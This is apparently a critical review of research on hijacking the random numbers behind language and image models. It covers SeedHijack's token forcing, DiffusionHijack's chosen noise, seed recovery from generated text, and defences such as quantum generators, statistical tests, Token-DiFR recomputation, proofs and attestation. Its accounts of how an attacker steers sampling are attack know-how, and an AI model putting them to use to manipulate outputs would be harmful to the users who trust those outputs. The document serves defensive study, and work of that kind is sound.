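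The researchers then tested two versions of Qwen2 and two of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran 180 trials on each model, and all 720 succeeded. They did not test models of 70 billion parameters or more, which they note may have sharper probability distributions that could affect the calculation.

These rates follow almost entirely from the sampling rule. If the number falls within a token's segment, the software picks that token, whatever the model's size or training. Testing more models therefore does little to strengthen the result. The trials mainly confirm that the replacement worked as programmed and that rounding rarely interfered.

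The rates also depend on which texts the researchers tried to force. They report targeting only tokens with a probability above about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the relative precision of the 32-bit numbers in the calculation, although they also write that an attacker could make a model produce "any desired token at any position".

The top-p filter excludes far more than that. At a threshold of 0.9, the least likely token it keeps and all the tokens it drops have a combined probability of more than 0.1. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and none of the dropped ones is more likely than the last one kept, so that last token must have a probability of at least 0.1/50,257, or about two in a million. In practice the cutoff is often much higher. Once the filter had dropped "wet" after "The weather is" in the earlier example, no random number could have selected it.

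At the 0.9 threshold, 179 of 180 trials succeeded, so almost all the target texts must have consisted of tokens that the filter kept. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose these texts. The 99.6 percent success rate therefore applies to texts the model could generate under its settings, not to every sentence an attacker might want.

The filter also complicates the explanation of the two failures. The researchers attribute both to target tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, whose segments were too narrow for the computer to represent. But one failure occurred at the 0.9 threshold, where the filter would have removed such a token regardless of rounding.

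### Which generator the frameworks use

You et al. state that an attacker can reconstruct the state of the Mersenne Twister from 624 outputs, and that it is the default generator in PyTorch, Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. They are wrong about the default for most language models in use, because these run on graphics processors. The framework survey by Prabhu and colleagues found that PyTorch uses Philox on that hardware. *Randompack* (Jónasson, 2026) lists the same default, and *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) reports that PyTorch includes both Philox and the Mersenne Twister.

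TensorFlow uses Philox by default on all hardware, and JAX uses Threefry, another counter-based design from the same library. vLLM also uses Philox. It draws a number for every candidate token, so SeedHijack's method of placing one number in one segment does not directly apply to it. The SeedHijack paper lists vLLM among the vulnerable systems but reports no test on it.

The mistake does not affect the measured success rates. The attacker replaces the generator's output and does not need to predict it, so the results do not depend on the weakness of the Mersenne Twister. Replacing the output of a cryptographic generator would have had the same effect.

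### What the text attack adds to a compromised program

Security engineers often object to demonstrations that start from control of the victim's program. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Raymond Chen (2024) discusses a report to Microsoft that an attacker could take over a program by changing a value in its memory. The demonstration started with full access to that memory, so the attacker already controlled the program. Chen argues that the real vulnerability would be whatever had given the attacker that access.

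Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do* raises the same objection to a reported attack that required administrator rights. An administrator could do the damage directly, so involving the supposedly vulnerable program was "just adding style points". A July 2026 post under the airtight-hatchway title compares a similar report to calling a lock insecure because someone inside the room can open the door.

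This is a strong objection to SeedHijack. A random number generator normally receives no information about a model's probabilities, but SeedHijack states that its attacker needs "direct access to the inference process's memory space" and the final probabilities for each token. Someone with that access could simply change the finished text. This would give them more choice than steering the random numbers, because they could use words that the top-p filter had removed.

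A replaced source without access to the probabilities would be much weaker. It could still return the same numbers every time, so that a repeated prompt got the same answer. But a draw of 0.9 selects whichever token's range in the cumulative distribution contains 0.9, and the attacker would not know which token that was for an unfamiliar prompt.

DiffusionHijack needs less access, because the attacker supplies the noise without reading anything the model computes. Someone who had compromised only the random source could therefore choose the picture if they knew the prompt, or influence its layout if they didn't. But the attacker that You and colleagues describe can run code in the victim's image software, and so could already replace the finished picture without this method.

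The researchers' best reply is that SeedHijack is harder to notice than direct tampering because the model's weights and probabilities remain correct. If so, an intruder who has already compromised the program can use the random source to hide the attack. Chen, too, accepts that secondary defences are useful for limiting the damage after a break-in, but insists that engineers still have to fix the vulnerability that allowed it.

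### The quantum random number defence

Both papers propose a quantum random number generator as the remedy. It measures a physical process whose outcome, according to quantum mechanics, is not determined in advance. The researchers used a plug-in card that measures quantum fluctuations of light and produces 600 million bits per second.

With quantum random numbers, the similarity between images fell to the level of an ordinary generator, as the first table shows. In a separate test of 100 trials on text, SeedHijack succeeded every time with the ordinary generator and never with quantum numbers, though zero successes in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The median time per token rose by 0.6 percent, but the 95th percentile rose by 59 percent, which the researchers attribute to delays in reading stored numbers.

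The results and the proof in the text paper differ on what the defence achieves. In the results, the researchers say that it reduces the attacker's success to about one in V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In the proof, the target token appears with whatever probability the model gives it. The proof is right, because after "The 44th U.S. president was Barack", an attacker who wanted "Obama" would nearly always get it, with or without the defence.

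The image defence bypasses the replaced source. The researchers passed the quantum noise directly to the image software as its initial noise, so the software never drew any from the replaced source. Ordinary noise from an untouched generator, passed in the same way, would also have broken the match. The researchers did not make that comparison, so their results cannot show that quantum numbers protect an image better than ordinary ones.

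As the paper describes it, the bypass also covers only the initial noise. When η is above 0, the sampler also needs fresh noise during the run, and the paper does not explain where this noise came from in the defended runs. The low similarity scores at η = 0.2 and 0.5 don't identify the source, because fresh initial noise alone would probably have changed the image.

#### The zero-probability theorem

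The image paper proves that the attacker's prepared noise has zero probability of exactly matching the quantum noise, however powerful the attacker's computer. The proof assumes that the quantum noise follows a continuous distribution and is independent of everything the attacker knows. Under any continuous distribution, the probability of hitting one exact point is zero, so the theorem holds equally for thermal noise or any other independent physical source. The theorem rules out only an exact match, but noise that is merely close might be enough for the attacker.

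Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the true probability is slightly above zero. The researchers put it at no more than 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶, based on how many different arrays 16,384 numbers of 64 bits each can form. But the number of possible arrays doesn't set an upper limit on the probability of any one of them. At least one face of a six-sided die must come up at least a sixth of the time, and a loaded die can favour that face much more. The real probability is certainly negligible, but so is the chance of guessing the noise from a good cryptographic generator with a secret 256-bit seed.

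#### Cheaper sources and trusted devices

You and colleagues concede that quantum hardware is not necessary to stop the image attacks they tested. Randomness from the operating system or from the random number instructions built into some processors costs almost nothing, and they write that it is immune to both variants of the attack, the one with fixed noise and the one with a fixed seed.

They still rank these options below quantum hardware, because some attacks can recover the state of an operating system's randomness pool and users of processor instructions have to trust the manufacturer. Their claim that a dedicated quantum device avoids this need for trust is doubtful. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the security of ordinary quantum devices depends on a detailed and trusted model of the hardware. Users have to assume that the device is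 perfectly calibrated and behaves exactly as the theory describes. Tampering may go undetected, and even altered impurities in a circuit can introduce errors that are hard to find.

Some methods can certify randomness from experimental results with less trust in the device. The text paper cites Bell's theorem, on which some of these methods rest, but doesn't describe certifying the card this way. It relies on statistical tests, which a good pseudorandom generator whose seed an attacker knows could also pass. In one test of a million numbers, the researchers found a p-value above 0.99 and took this as confirmation that the numbers were uniform. A perfect random source produces a value that high in only one test in a hundred, so the result is not evidence of unusual quality.

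#### A replaced call to quantum hardware

In the text paper, You and colleagues say that a cryptographic generator would not be a sufficient defence, because an attacker who can replace the generator can return any numbers they like, however strong the original algorithm was. The same argument applies to quantum hardware. A program gets its numbers from other software, rather than by observing the light in the card, and uses whatever it receives. If an attacker replaced that software, the card could go on producing perfect random numbers that never reached the model.

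The researchers reply that tampering with the card's output requires access to the hardware or its driver, which is harder to get than access to a software library. But the attacker in their threat model already controls part of the program that receives the card's numbers, so does not need to tamper with its output.

The researchers also generated the numbers beforehand instead of taking them from the card as the models ran, storing 50 million in about 400 megabytes. Anyone who can read this store knows the coming draws and, with write access, can choose them, so the security of the stored numbers depends on ordinary file protection. The store holds enough for about 3,000 images of 512 by 512 pixels, after which the software has to refill it or reuse numbers. Neither paper reports a test against an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

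Quantum random numbers do not come from a seed, so a user who wants to reproduce an image has to save the entire array of initial noise and any later noise.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees less urgency. In *Quantum networking technologies* (2025), it lists machine learning among the uses of random numbers for which unpredictability and assurance matter, and says that classical generators have met these needs for many years and still do. It also says quantum devices could produce numbers faster and make it possible to detect a deteriorating source quickly. The NCSC wants researchers to focus on assurance of the raw sources, their integration into finished devices, and their role in larger, mostly classical systems. Both hijacking attacks took place in the classical part, between the source of the numbers and the model that used them.

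## What statistical tests, recomputation and software audits can detect

Someone who wants to know whether a model received trustworthy random numbers can test the numbers, read the software that supplies them, repeat the calculation with a trusted generator, or check where the software came from. Statistical tests need the least access because they use only a sample of the numbers. They can detect a wrong distribution, but not a trapdoor like the one in Dual EC, which leaves no statistical trace.

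### An altered generator and a false safety margin

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tested how well these methods detect a generator that someone has slightly altered. They cite Dual EC as evidence that capable attackers do tamper with random number generators. They attacked randomised smoothing, which measures how much an image can change before a classifier might change its answer.

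Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, the method certifies a radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. No change to the image smaller than R should alter the most common answer. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.58. The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian. With other noise, the classifier may give the same answer more often, and the formula then certifies a radius that is too large.

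The researchers altered PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy, in three ways, each at four strengths. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with each version, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. For five of the twelve versions, the table compares the certified radius with the one obtained using the unaltered generator, counting only images that the classifier labelled the same way in both cases.

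| Effect on the noise | Strength | Radius 1.5 to 2 times too large | Radius more than doubled | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | Strongest | 10% of images | 18% of images | 81 times |
| Lopsided | Weakest | 4% | 5% | 18 times |
| Closer to zero | Strongest | 10% | 16% | 41 times |
| Closer to zero | Weakest | 3% | 4% | 6 times |
| Farther from zero | Strongest | 2% | 2% | 2 times |

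The factor of 81, which the paper's abstract emphasises, comes from one image and the strongest version of one alteration. It also sounds more dramatic than it is, because the image had almost no certified robustness to begin with. With 10,000 copies and this σ, the method cannot certify a radius above about 0.8, so the image's radius without the alteration was at most about 0.01.

Smaller errors can still matter. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier work on a different set of images, where the chance of finding a change that fools the classifier was 17 percent within 1.5 times the honest radius and 53 percent within twice that radius.

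Monitoring the classifier's accuracy would not reliably expose the tampering. With the weakest lopsided noise, the classifier still correctly labelled 363 of the 374 images it had labelled correctly before. The strongest noise reduced the number of correctly labelled images from 374 to 314, which an attentive user might notice.

### How much data the tests need

The researchers ran the altered generators through SP 800-22, a suite of 15 tests that NIST first published in 2001. Each test computes a p-value from a stream of bits. The p-value is the probability that a perfectly random source would give a result at least as unusual. For example, the frequency test compares the number of ones and zeros, and the runs test checks how often the stream switches between them.

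They tested 1,000 streams of a million bits from each generator. By NIST's guideline, a good generator should pass at least 980 times.

| Test | Unaltered PCG64 | Weakest lopsided version | Weakest closer-to-zero version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 991 | 299 | 309 |
| Cumulative sums | 992 | 322 | 323 |
| Runs | 990 | 805 | 233 |
| Matrix rank | 991 | 986 | 994 |
| Linear complexity | 990 | 989 | 992 |

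The first three tests detected all twelve altered versions, while the last two detected none. The paper's claim that the NIST suite fails to catch the attacks therefore applies only to shorter streams. For the two versions in the table, the pass rate on the tests that detected the alterations fell clearly only when streams were longer than 100,000 bits, whereas NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits.

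Statistical tests can detect smaller biases in longer bit sequences. If a generator produces ones 50.2 percent of the time, 10,000 bits will contain about 20 extra ones on average, which is less than the standard deviation of 50 for a fair source. A million bits will contain about 2,000 extra ones, or four times the standard deviation of 500. The initial noise for one 512 by 512 image in Stable Diffusion uses about a million bits if the software draws 64 bits per number, so a single image can provide enough data to find a bias of this size.

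One result in the study looks like an error. The Mersenne Twister failed the frequency test on all 1,000 streams, which would mean that it produces far too many ones or zeros. That is hard to reconcile with the proof that its outputs are evenly distributed. The researchers may have stored its 32-bit outputs in a 64-bit format and tested the padding too, but the paper does not discuss this. They welcome the failure because the Mersenne Twister is unsuitable for security, but the reason it is unsuitable is that observers can predict its outputs, which the frequency test does not measure.

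Dahiya and colleagues mistakenly describe PCG64, which passed every test, as cryptographically secure and certified by NIST. According to Prabhu and colleagues, none of NumPy's generators, which include PCG64, is cryptographically secure.

Tests on raw bits can also miss errors in the conversion to Gaussian numbers. The researchers therefore applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample follows a bell curve, to 5,000 converted numbers from each generator. At NIST's threshold of 0.01, the weakest lopsided version failed with a p-value of about 0.000002, while the weakest closer-to-zero version passed with a p-value of 0.045.

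Repeating the tests makes altered generators easier to detect. When the researchers ran six tests for the bell curve 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes, every altered generator began to fail all six at 10,000 numbers or fewer. The noise that fell farther from zero was the easiest to detect in the raw bits but the hardest after conversion, so it makes sense to test at both stages.

Dahiya and colleagues recommend several such tests on samples of about 100,000 numbers. But at that size, one of the six, the Lilliefors test, also rejected the unaltered generator. A user would first need to run the tests on a trusted generator to learn how often they raise false alarms.

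The full NIST suite takes hours to run, so Dahiya and colleagues consider it impractical for continuous testing while a model is running. They suggest separate tests for certifying a system and for monitoring it.

In one attack, DiffusionHijack restarted an ordinary generator from the same seed for every run. No test of distribution would have exposed this, because the numbers within any one run were distributed as usual. Comparing the initial noise from two runs would have revealed the repetition, but only if the tester could see the numbers that reached the model.

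### NIST no longer wants its suite used for cryptography

SP 800-22, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010), states that no set of tests can certify a generator for a particular use and that testing "cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis". Vendors used the suite as a certificate anyway. The cryptography company PQShield (2022) called it "obsoleted but still harmful" and complained that people were still presenting test results as the only evidence that a generator was fit for cryptography.

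NIST (2022) announced in April that it would revise the document and explicitly reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. It also planned to consider support for shorter sequences and to improve the accompanying software. NIST's news page *Random Bit Generation RBG*, last updated in December 2025, still lists no draft of the revision. *Testing the tests opportunities for corrections and improvements* identifies imprecise constants, miscalculated examples and programming errors in the official version, for NIST to correct when it revises the suite.

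NIST's guidance on building secure generators is in a separate series, SP 800-90, which once included Dual EC. Part A specifies the algorithms, Part B covers the physical sources that supply their seeds, and Part C explains how to combine the two. NIST completed the series in September 2025 with the final version of Part C, *Recommendation for RBG Constructions*.

Part A is already due for another revision. NIST (2025) asked for comments by November 2025 and plans to add a generator based on SHAKE, a standard family of hash functions. The work was still under way in April 2026, according to the conference listing for *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (ICMC, 2026).

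The series is intended for both cryptographic and other uses, but it covers random bits. A diffusion model needs Gaussian numbers, and software can convert secure bits into them incorrectly. Dahiya and colleagues want standards for machine learning to include tests of the distributions that models use.

### What an audit of the frameworks found

A software audit can find weaknesses that no output test would reveal, such as a predictable seed. For a February 2026 study, Prabhu and colleagues read the code and documentation of popular machine learning software and recorded how each program chooses a seed when the user does not supply one. They also checked whether each program's developers test that its random numbers follow the right distribution.

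| Software | Default seed | Distribution tests |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Operating system randomness, but the clock on 32-bit Windows | None for functions used in machine learning |
| TensorFlow | Operating system randomness | Two distributions, only when used with Keras |
| JAX | None, the user must supply it | None |
| Keras | The fixed text "global_seed" | None |
| TensorFlow's own version of Keras | A number from 1 to 1 billion | None |
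| NumPy | Operating system randomness | None |
| JAX Privacy | None, the user must supply it | Gaussian |
| TensorFlow Privacy | The clock, for some methods | None |

Most of these projects have simpler tests, which check, for instance, that a seed gives the same numbers each time or that the numbers fall within the expected range. Such tests can catch accidental changes, but they do not check whether the numbers have the right distribution. Prabhu and colleagues know of no framework among those they studied that runs its generators through a full test suite such as NIST's.

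The danger of a predictable seed depends on what the random numbers are for. Differential privacy protects the people in a training set by adding secret noise during training. TensorFlow Federated, which trains a model on data held by many participants, takes the seed for some of this noise from the server's clock. If a participant can narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window, and the clock counts in microseconds, only 10 million seeds are possible. A computer can try them all and subtract the noise.

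A common type of privacy audit did not detect weak generators. Prabhu and colleagues used DeltaSiege, a tool that checks a program's output for violations of differential privacy, to test the Opacus library with a cryptographic generator and with an ordinary one. They ran it ten times at each of six privacy settings. With protection against a known rounding problem switched on, it reported 36 violations in 60 runs with the cryptographic generator and 32 with the ordinary one. DeltaSiege looks at how the noise changes the output, and both generators produce noise with the same distribution.

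Opacus recommends a cryptographic generator for final training but does not use one by default because it is slower. The add-on that supplies it, torchcsprng, has not been updated since 2021. To use it with current versions of Opacus and PyTorch, users have to build it from source, as Prabhu and colleagues did.

### RNGGuard

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard to fix insecure uses of random numbers without waiting for each project to change its code. It first analyses a library's source code to find every function that depends, directly or indirectly, on a few basic random functions. When the program runs, RNGGuard replaces those basic functions in memory.

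The tool's static mode enforces rules about how programs generate random numbers. For example, it seeds PyTorch's generator from the operating system if the program has not supplied its own generator, and it uses a cryptographic generator for differential privacy. The dynamic mode tests the numbers in samples of 100 as the program draws them, and issues a warning if the p-value falls below 0.01.

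The researchers measured the cost by training a small image classifier for one pass through its data, with and without differential privacy.

| Setting | No differential privacy | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Without RNGGuard | 15 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Static mode | 22 seconds | 16.5 percent slower |
| Dynamic mode | 132 seconds | 571 seconds |
| Dynamic mode, tests run alongside training | not reported | 374 seconds |
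| Dynamic mode, alongside training, one sequence in ten | not reported | 108 seconds |

The paper reports a 650 percent overhead for the dynamic mode with differential privacy. But an increase from 55 to 571 seconds is about 940 percent, so one of the figures must be wrong or refer to a different baseline.

Monitoring might slow image generation less than it slows training. In a separate measurement, drawing and testing 1,000 Gaussian numbers took about 1.6 milliseconds. At that rate, drawing and testing the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's initial noise would take about 26 milliseconds, much less than the time needed to generate an image. Prabhu and colleagues did not test RNGGuard on a generative model.

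The small samples limit what the dynamic mode can find. For continuous distributions it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. With 100 numbers and a significance threshold of 0.01, the gap must be at least about 0.16 to trigger a warning. Noise with no negative values, which has a gap of 0.5, would almost certainly trigger one, but many subtler changes would not reliably do so. A perfect generator would also trigger a warning about once per hundred tests, and a training run involves many tests.

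In the paper's one demonstration against deliberate tampering, the researchers changed a function that should draw a model's starting weights from a Gaussian distribution so that it used a uniform one. RNGGuard detected the change in both modes and restored the Gaussian distribution. After 25 passes through the data, the repaired model reached 21.37 percent accuracy, compared with 21.09 percent for an untampered model.

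This shows that RNGGuard can find a large change in a function it is set up to check. But it runs inside the Python program it protects, so it offers much less assurance against the attacker You and colleagues assume, who already controls that program.

### Repeating the draw from a declared seed

A recomputation check looks for a specific sequence of numbers rather than a general pattern. The provider declares the seed and settings, and a verifier with the same model repeats the run using a trusted random number generator and compares the results. If someone has replaced the provider's generator, its numbers will differ from the verifier's, even if they look perfectly random. The check would detect the replacements in both hijacking attacks if the provider had declared an ordinary seed and the verifier could reproduce the rest of the calculation.

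A provider could pass the check even after trying several seeds and declaring the one that gave the output it preferred. Letting the user choose the seed prevents this.

Repeating only the random draw would be fast, and the numbers should match almost exactly because most rounding differences arise later, inside the model. But the verifier would need a record of the numbers the model actually received, and that record would come from the same software that may have replaced them. Comparing finished outputs avoids this problem, but the verifier has to allow for rounding differences.

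*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents such a comparison for language models, called Token-DiFR. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer to the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position without generating the text again one token at a time. It then applies the random numbers from the shared seed to work out which token the provider should have picked at each position.

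The score for each token depends on how far it was from winning the random draw. In the earlier vLLM example, the values were 0.42 for "sunny", 0.60 for "cold" and 0.22 for "wet", so the software should pick "cold". Token-DiFR compares the logarithms of these values:

- If the provider reports "cold", the score is 0.
- If it reports "sunny", the score is ln(0.60/0.42) ≈ 0.36.
- If it reports "wet", the score is ln(0.60/0.22) ≈ 1.0.

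A small score may come from rounding, which can reverse the order of two nearly equal tokens. A large score is harder to explain by rounding. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with scores from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model. With a shared seed, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. They then looked for four deliberate faults while limiting false alarms to 1 percent. For the two smaller models, they reliably detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. Compression of the model's weights to 4 bits was about as easy to detect, but detecting a subtler compression of its working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

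Differences in hardware weakened the check for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the honest runs came from several kinds of graphics processor, the verifier could still detect a wrong seed within a few thousand tokens, but the average score did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Using the same hardware and software as the provider solved the problem. The researchers also left Hugging Face's program out of the main comparison for this model because its honest output differed from the other programs' output by about as much as output generated with compressed memory did.

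These results apply best to a generator that is wrong throughout an answer. An attacker who forces a few words in a long text changes only a few scores, and the average may hide them. The closest experiment used a faulty sampler that, for 1 percent of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random from either the 2 or the 32 most likely tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modest number of tokens was enough to detect both versions of the fault. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the average score missed the 2-token version, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large deviations detected it. These errors were random, so the experiment does not show how well the check would find a phrase chosen by an attacker.

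Sampling faults also happen by accident. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at the AI company Anthropic that kept its software from picking the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went undetected for weeks.

The check requires the provider to compute and send nothing extra. The verifier needs only one pass per answer and can check a random sample of answers. But it also needs the model's weights, so customers of a company that keeps its weights secret cannot do the check themselves. The provider must also let the user set the seed and disclose exactly how its sampler works. Greedy decoding removes these last two requirements, but it uses no random numbers and so cannot test the generator.

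### Recomputing images

Images are harder to compare. Conde and colleagues found that reproducing one exactly usually requires running the same batch on the same hardware. A verifier would therefore need every prompt in the batch, which on a commercial service may include other customers' prompts.

Without the full batch, the verifier has to accept images that are similar but not identical. How well this works depends on the model. For SDXL, the average similarity was 0.876 between images generated alone and in a batch, and 0.400 between images that You et al. made from different noise. A threshold between these values might separate honest images from those made with the wrong noise, but the two studies used different prompts and neither measured the error rate of such a threshold.

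The same approach would fail for the autoregressive model Emu3.5. In Conde and colleagues' tests at 16 bits, honest pairs scored from 0.008 to 0.987, so some had almost nothing in common. For Janus-Pro-7B, another autoregressive model, switching to a different kind of processor changed images about as much as generating them in a batch instead of alone. By contrast, HiDream-O1 at 16 bits produced exactly the same image alone and in a batch, so a verifier with the right hardware could require an exact match.

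### Proofs that include the random draw

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier confirm a calculation without repeating it. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights in advance, then supplies a proof with each answer that it came from those weights. Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical in 2025, citing a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

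Proofs became much faster within a year. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The proof covers the random choice of every token, and the seed for those choices depends on a number supplied by the user. A provider that used a different random number to change a token could not produce a valid proof.

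Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences and makes the calculation exactly repeatable but also changes the model. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. Producing a proof is 41 to 50 times slower than computing the tokens in Solberg's own system, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and an ordinary processor core needs 19 seconds to check it. The proof also reveals some information about the weights, so Solberg intends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

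Some proofs of this kind do not cover sampling. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret, does not check sampling.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a separate design that also hides the weights but works with a provider's normal software. It checks random samples of the calculation. At the default settings, it guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the sampling from what the system protects against. Its main purpose is to prove that a provider ran the model it advertised, which does not establish that all the random numbers were generated honestly.

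### Signed software and attestation

Many users check a downloaded model by comparing a hash of its weight file with the one the developer published. This check does not cover the random number generator, which is part of other software, such as PyTorch or an image program.

More elaborate checks of the model can have the same gap. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the values inside the model and can detect 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens. But a provider could take text from any source, run the correct model over it and record the right internal values. The comparison would confirm that the model had processed the text without showing that the model's sampler had chosen it.

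To check the generator, users have to verify the rest of the software too. A publisher's digital signature on a package lets users detect whether someone else has altered it after release. Prabhu and colleagues say developers can integrate existing tools for this purpose, such as Sigstore and in-toto, directly into machine learning systems. These tools protect against a tampered copy of PyTorch, for example, but not against a weakness that PyTorch's own developers introduced by mistake or on purpose.

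A signature also does not show that the program matches its published source code. Reproducible builds make compilation fully repeatable, so several people can check for a match by compiling the same source independently and comparing the results. Any difference suggests that someone altered the program during or after compilation.

Neither signature checks nor exact rebuilds would have stopped the attack on Juniper. The intruder changed Q in the source code before the company released its software, so Juniper's signature on the altered version would have been valid, and a rebuild from the same source would have matched it. To catch the attack, someone had to notice that the constant had changed and ask why.

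Signatures and builds describe the software that a provider has installed, while attestation helps a remote user check what is running. Some processors support this by running a program in a protected area, measuring its code and signing the measurement with a key that the manufacturer installed. The user compares the measurement with that of a version they trust. If the measurement includes the random number library, replacing the generator would change the measurement.

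Song points out that attestation requires users to trust the hardware manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from its physical behaviour. Attestation also works only on processors that support it, which according to Song excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The measurement covers only the code, so if an approved program accepts a seed or stored random numbers from outside the protected area, whoever supplies them can influence the output without changing the measurement.

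## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Dahiya and colleagues use Dual EC to defend their most doubtful assumption, that an attacker could get at the random number generator behind someone else's model. They concede that this may seem unrealistic, but reply that it has already happened to users of RSA's libraries. Neither of the two hijacking papers mentions Dual EC. The one on text, by You and colleagues, instead cites SolarWinds and XZ Utils, where intruders put malicious code into trusted software before it reached users. Those cases are closer to the hijacking attacks because the intruders altered a product, whereas a product with Dual EC did exactly what its specification required.

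### The case for the comparison

Few users of machine learning software ask where its random numbers come from, just as few buyers of encryption software asked where the point Q came from. Dahiya and colleagues observe that developers leave random number generation to the compiler, the cloud provider or another part of the toolchain. Prabhu and colleagues traced TensorFlow's seeds through a low-level library called TSL to the C++ standard library, and from there to the operating system. JAX also depends on TSL, through a compiler called XLA. Prabhu and colleagues argue that such layers make it difficult to fully verify where the numbers come from and leave room for covert tampering.

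Users also inherit the behavior of the libraries their software depends on. Scikit-learn takes all its random numbers from NumPy, and TensorFlow Federated gets its privacy noise through TensorFlow Privacy. A weakness can spread this way without any attacker. On CPUs, PyTorch uses only the lowest 32 bits of a seed, even when a program supplies 64. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) reports that five image programs inherited this limit, including ComfyUI, InvokeAI and, in some configurations, Hugging Face's Diffusers. BSAFE customers got Dual EC in much the same way, by accepting a default.

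The output looks normal in both cases. Dual EC produces the same numbers whether or not anyone knows the trapdoor. A picture made from noise an attacker chose is still an output of the unmodified model, so nobody can tell from that one picture that anything is wrong.

Dahiya and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an analyst uses randomised smoothing to decide whether a satellite image really shows an enemy tank. Someone who controls the noise could make a false detection look reliable, or make a correct one look so uncertain that the analyst ignores it. Dual EC is good evidence that a capable adversary may consider a random number generator worth compromising. This supports their argument that designers of machine learning systems should include the generator among the things an attacker might tamper with.

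They overstate how widely Dual EC was used, though. They write that from 2006 to 2013 the NSA had a backdoor in the generator that "all cryptographic encryption" used by default. Dual EC was one of four generators in the NIST standard and the default in RSA's BSAFE, not in encryption generally. They also write that RSA adopted it despite concerns researchers had raised by 2005, but RSA made it the default in 2004. Most certified products that included Dual EC probably never ran it, so the case does not show that one compromised generator can affect nearly everyone.

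### Seeds that users publish

The Dual EC trapdoor was dangerous because a server's next random number might become an encryption key. But people who generate images often want to share their random numbers, or at least the seed that produces them. A user who keeps the seed and changes one word of the prompt can see how that change affects the picture. On CivitAI, a site where people share generated images, many pictures come with their seed, prompt and sampler settings.

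The software encourages users to generate noise from a seed. Of the 13 programs that Prabhu and colleagues surveyed, 12 let users set the seed, and JAX requires them to. A PyTorch extension has a cryptographic mode that draws its numbers from the operating system, but this mode does not accept a seed. Users could instead save the noise and reload it later, but Mächtle and colleagues write that current image programs do not work this way.

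Even if someone knew in advance every random number that a language model would draw for a stranger, they would also need the model, the stranger's prompt and the sampling settings to work out the answer. Anyone who has all three can already run the model and see what kind of answer the stranger is likely to get, so the random numbers add only the exact wording. By contrast, an eavesdropper who predicts a server's secret number can read other people's messages that would otherwise be unreadable.

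The designers of the usual machine learning generators also never claimed that their output was unpredictable. In *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI*, Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025) report practical attacks that need few resources on Philox and Threefry, which they count among the most widely deployed generators in AI. Such attacks would disqualify a cryptographic generator, but here they mostly confirm the warning against cryptographic use that came with these generators.

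It also removes most of the reason for a trapdoor. A trapdoor is valuable because it lets its holder do something that is infeasible for everyone else, but anyone with the right skills can predict these generators. A hidden key that predicted the random numbers in an image or text model would therefore add little.

### Recovering seeds from text and images

An outsider may not need to attack the generator's algorithm, because many programs use seeds of only 32 bits. In June 2026, Mächtle and colleagues showed that a finished text often contains enough information to identify the seed used to generate it. They generated 750 texts of up to 500 tokens with six models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using a random 32-bit seed for each text. They recovered the correct seed for 84.5 percent of the texts, given the text, the prompt and the model. Successful recoveries took an average of 34 seconds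 on one high-end graphics processor.

| Type of text | Seeds recovered | Tokens that left the model no choice |
|---|---|---|
| News in English | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| News in German | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Stories | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| Answers to medical questions | 80.0% | 8.1% |
| Computer code | 56.7% | 24.4% |

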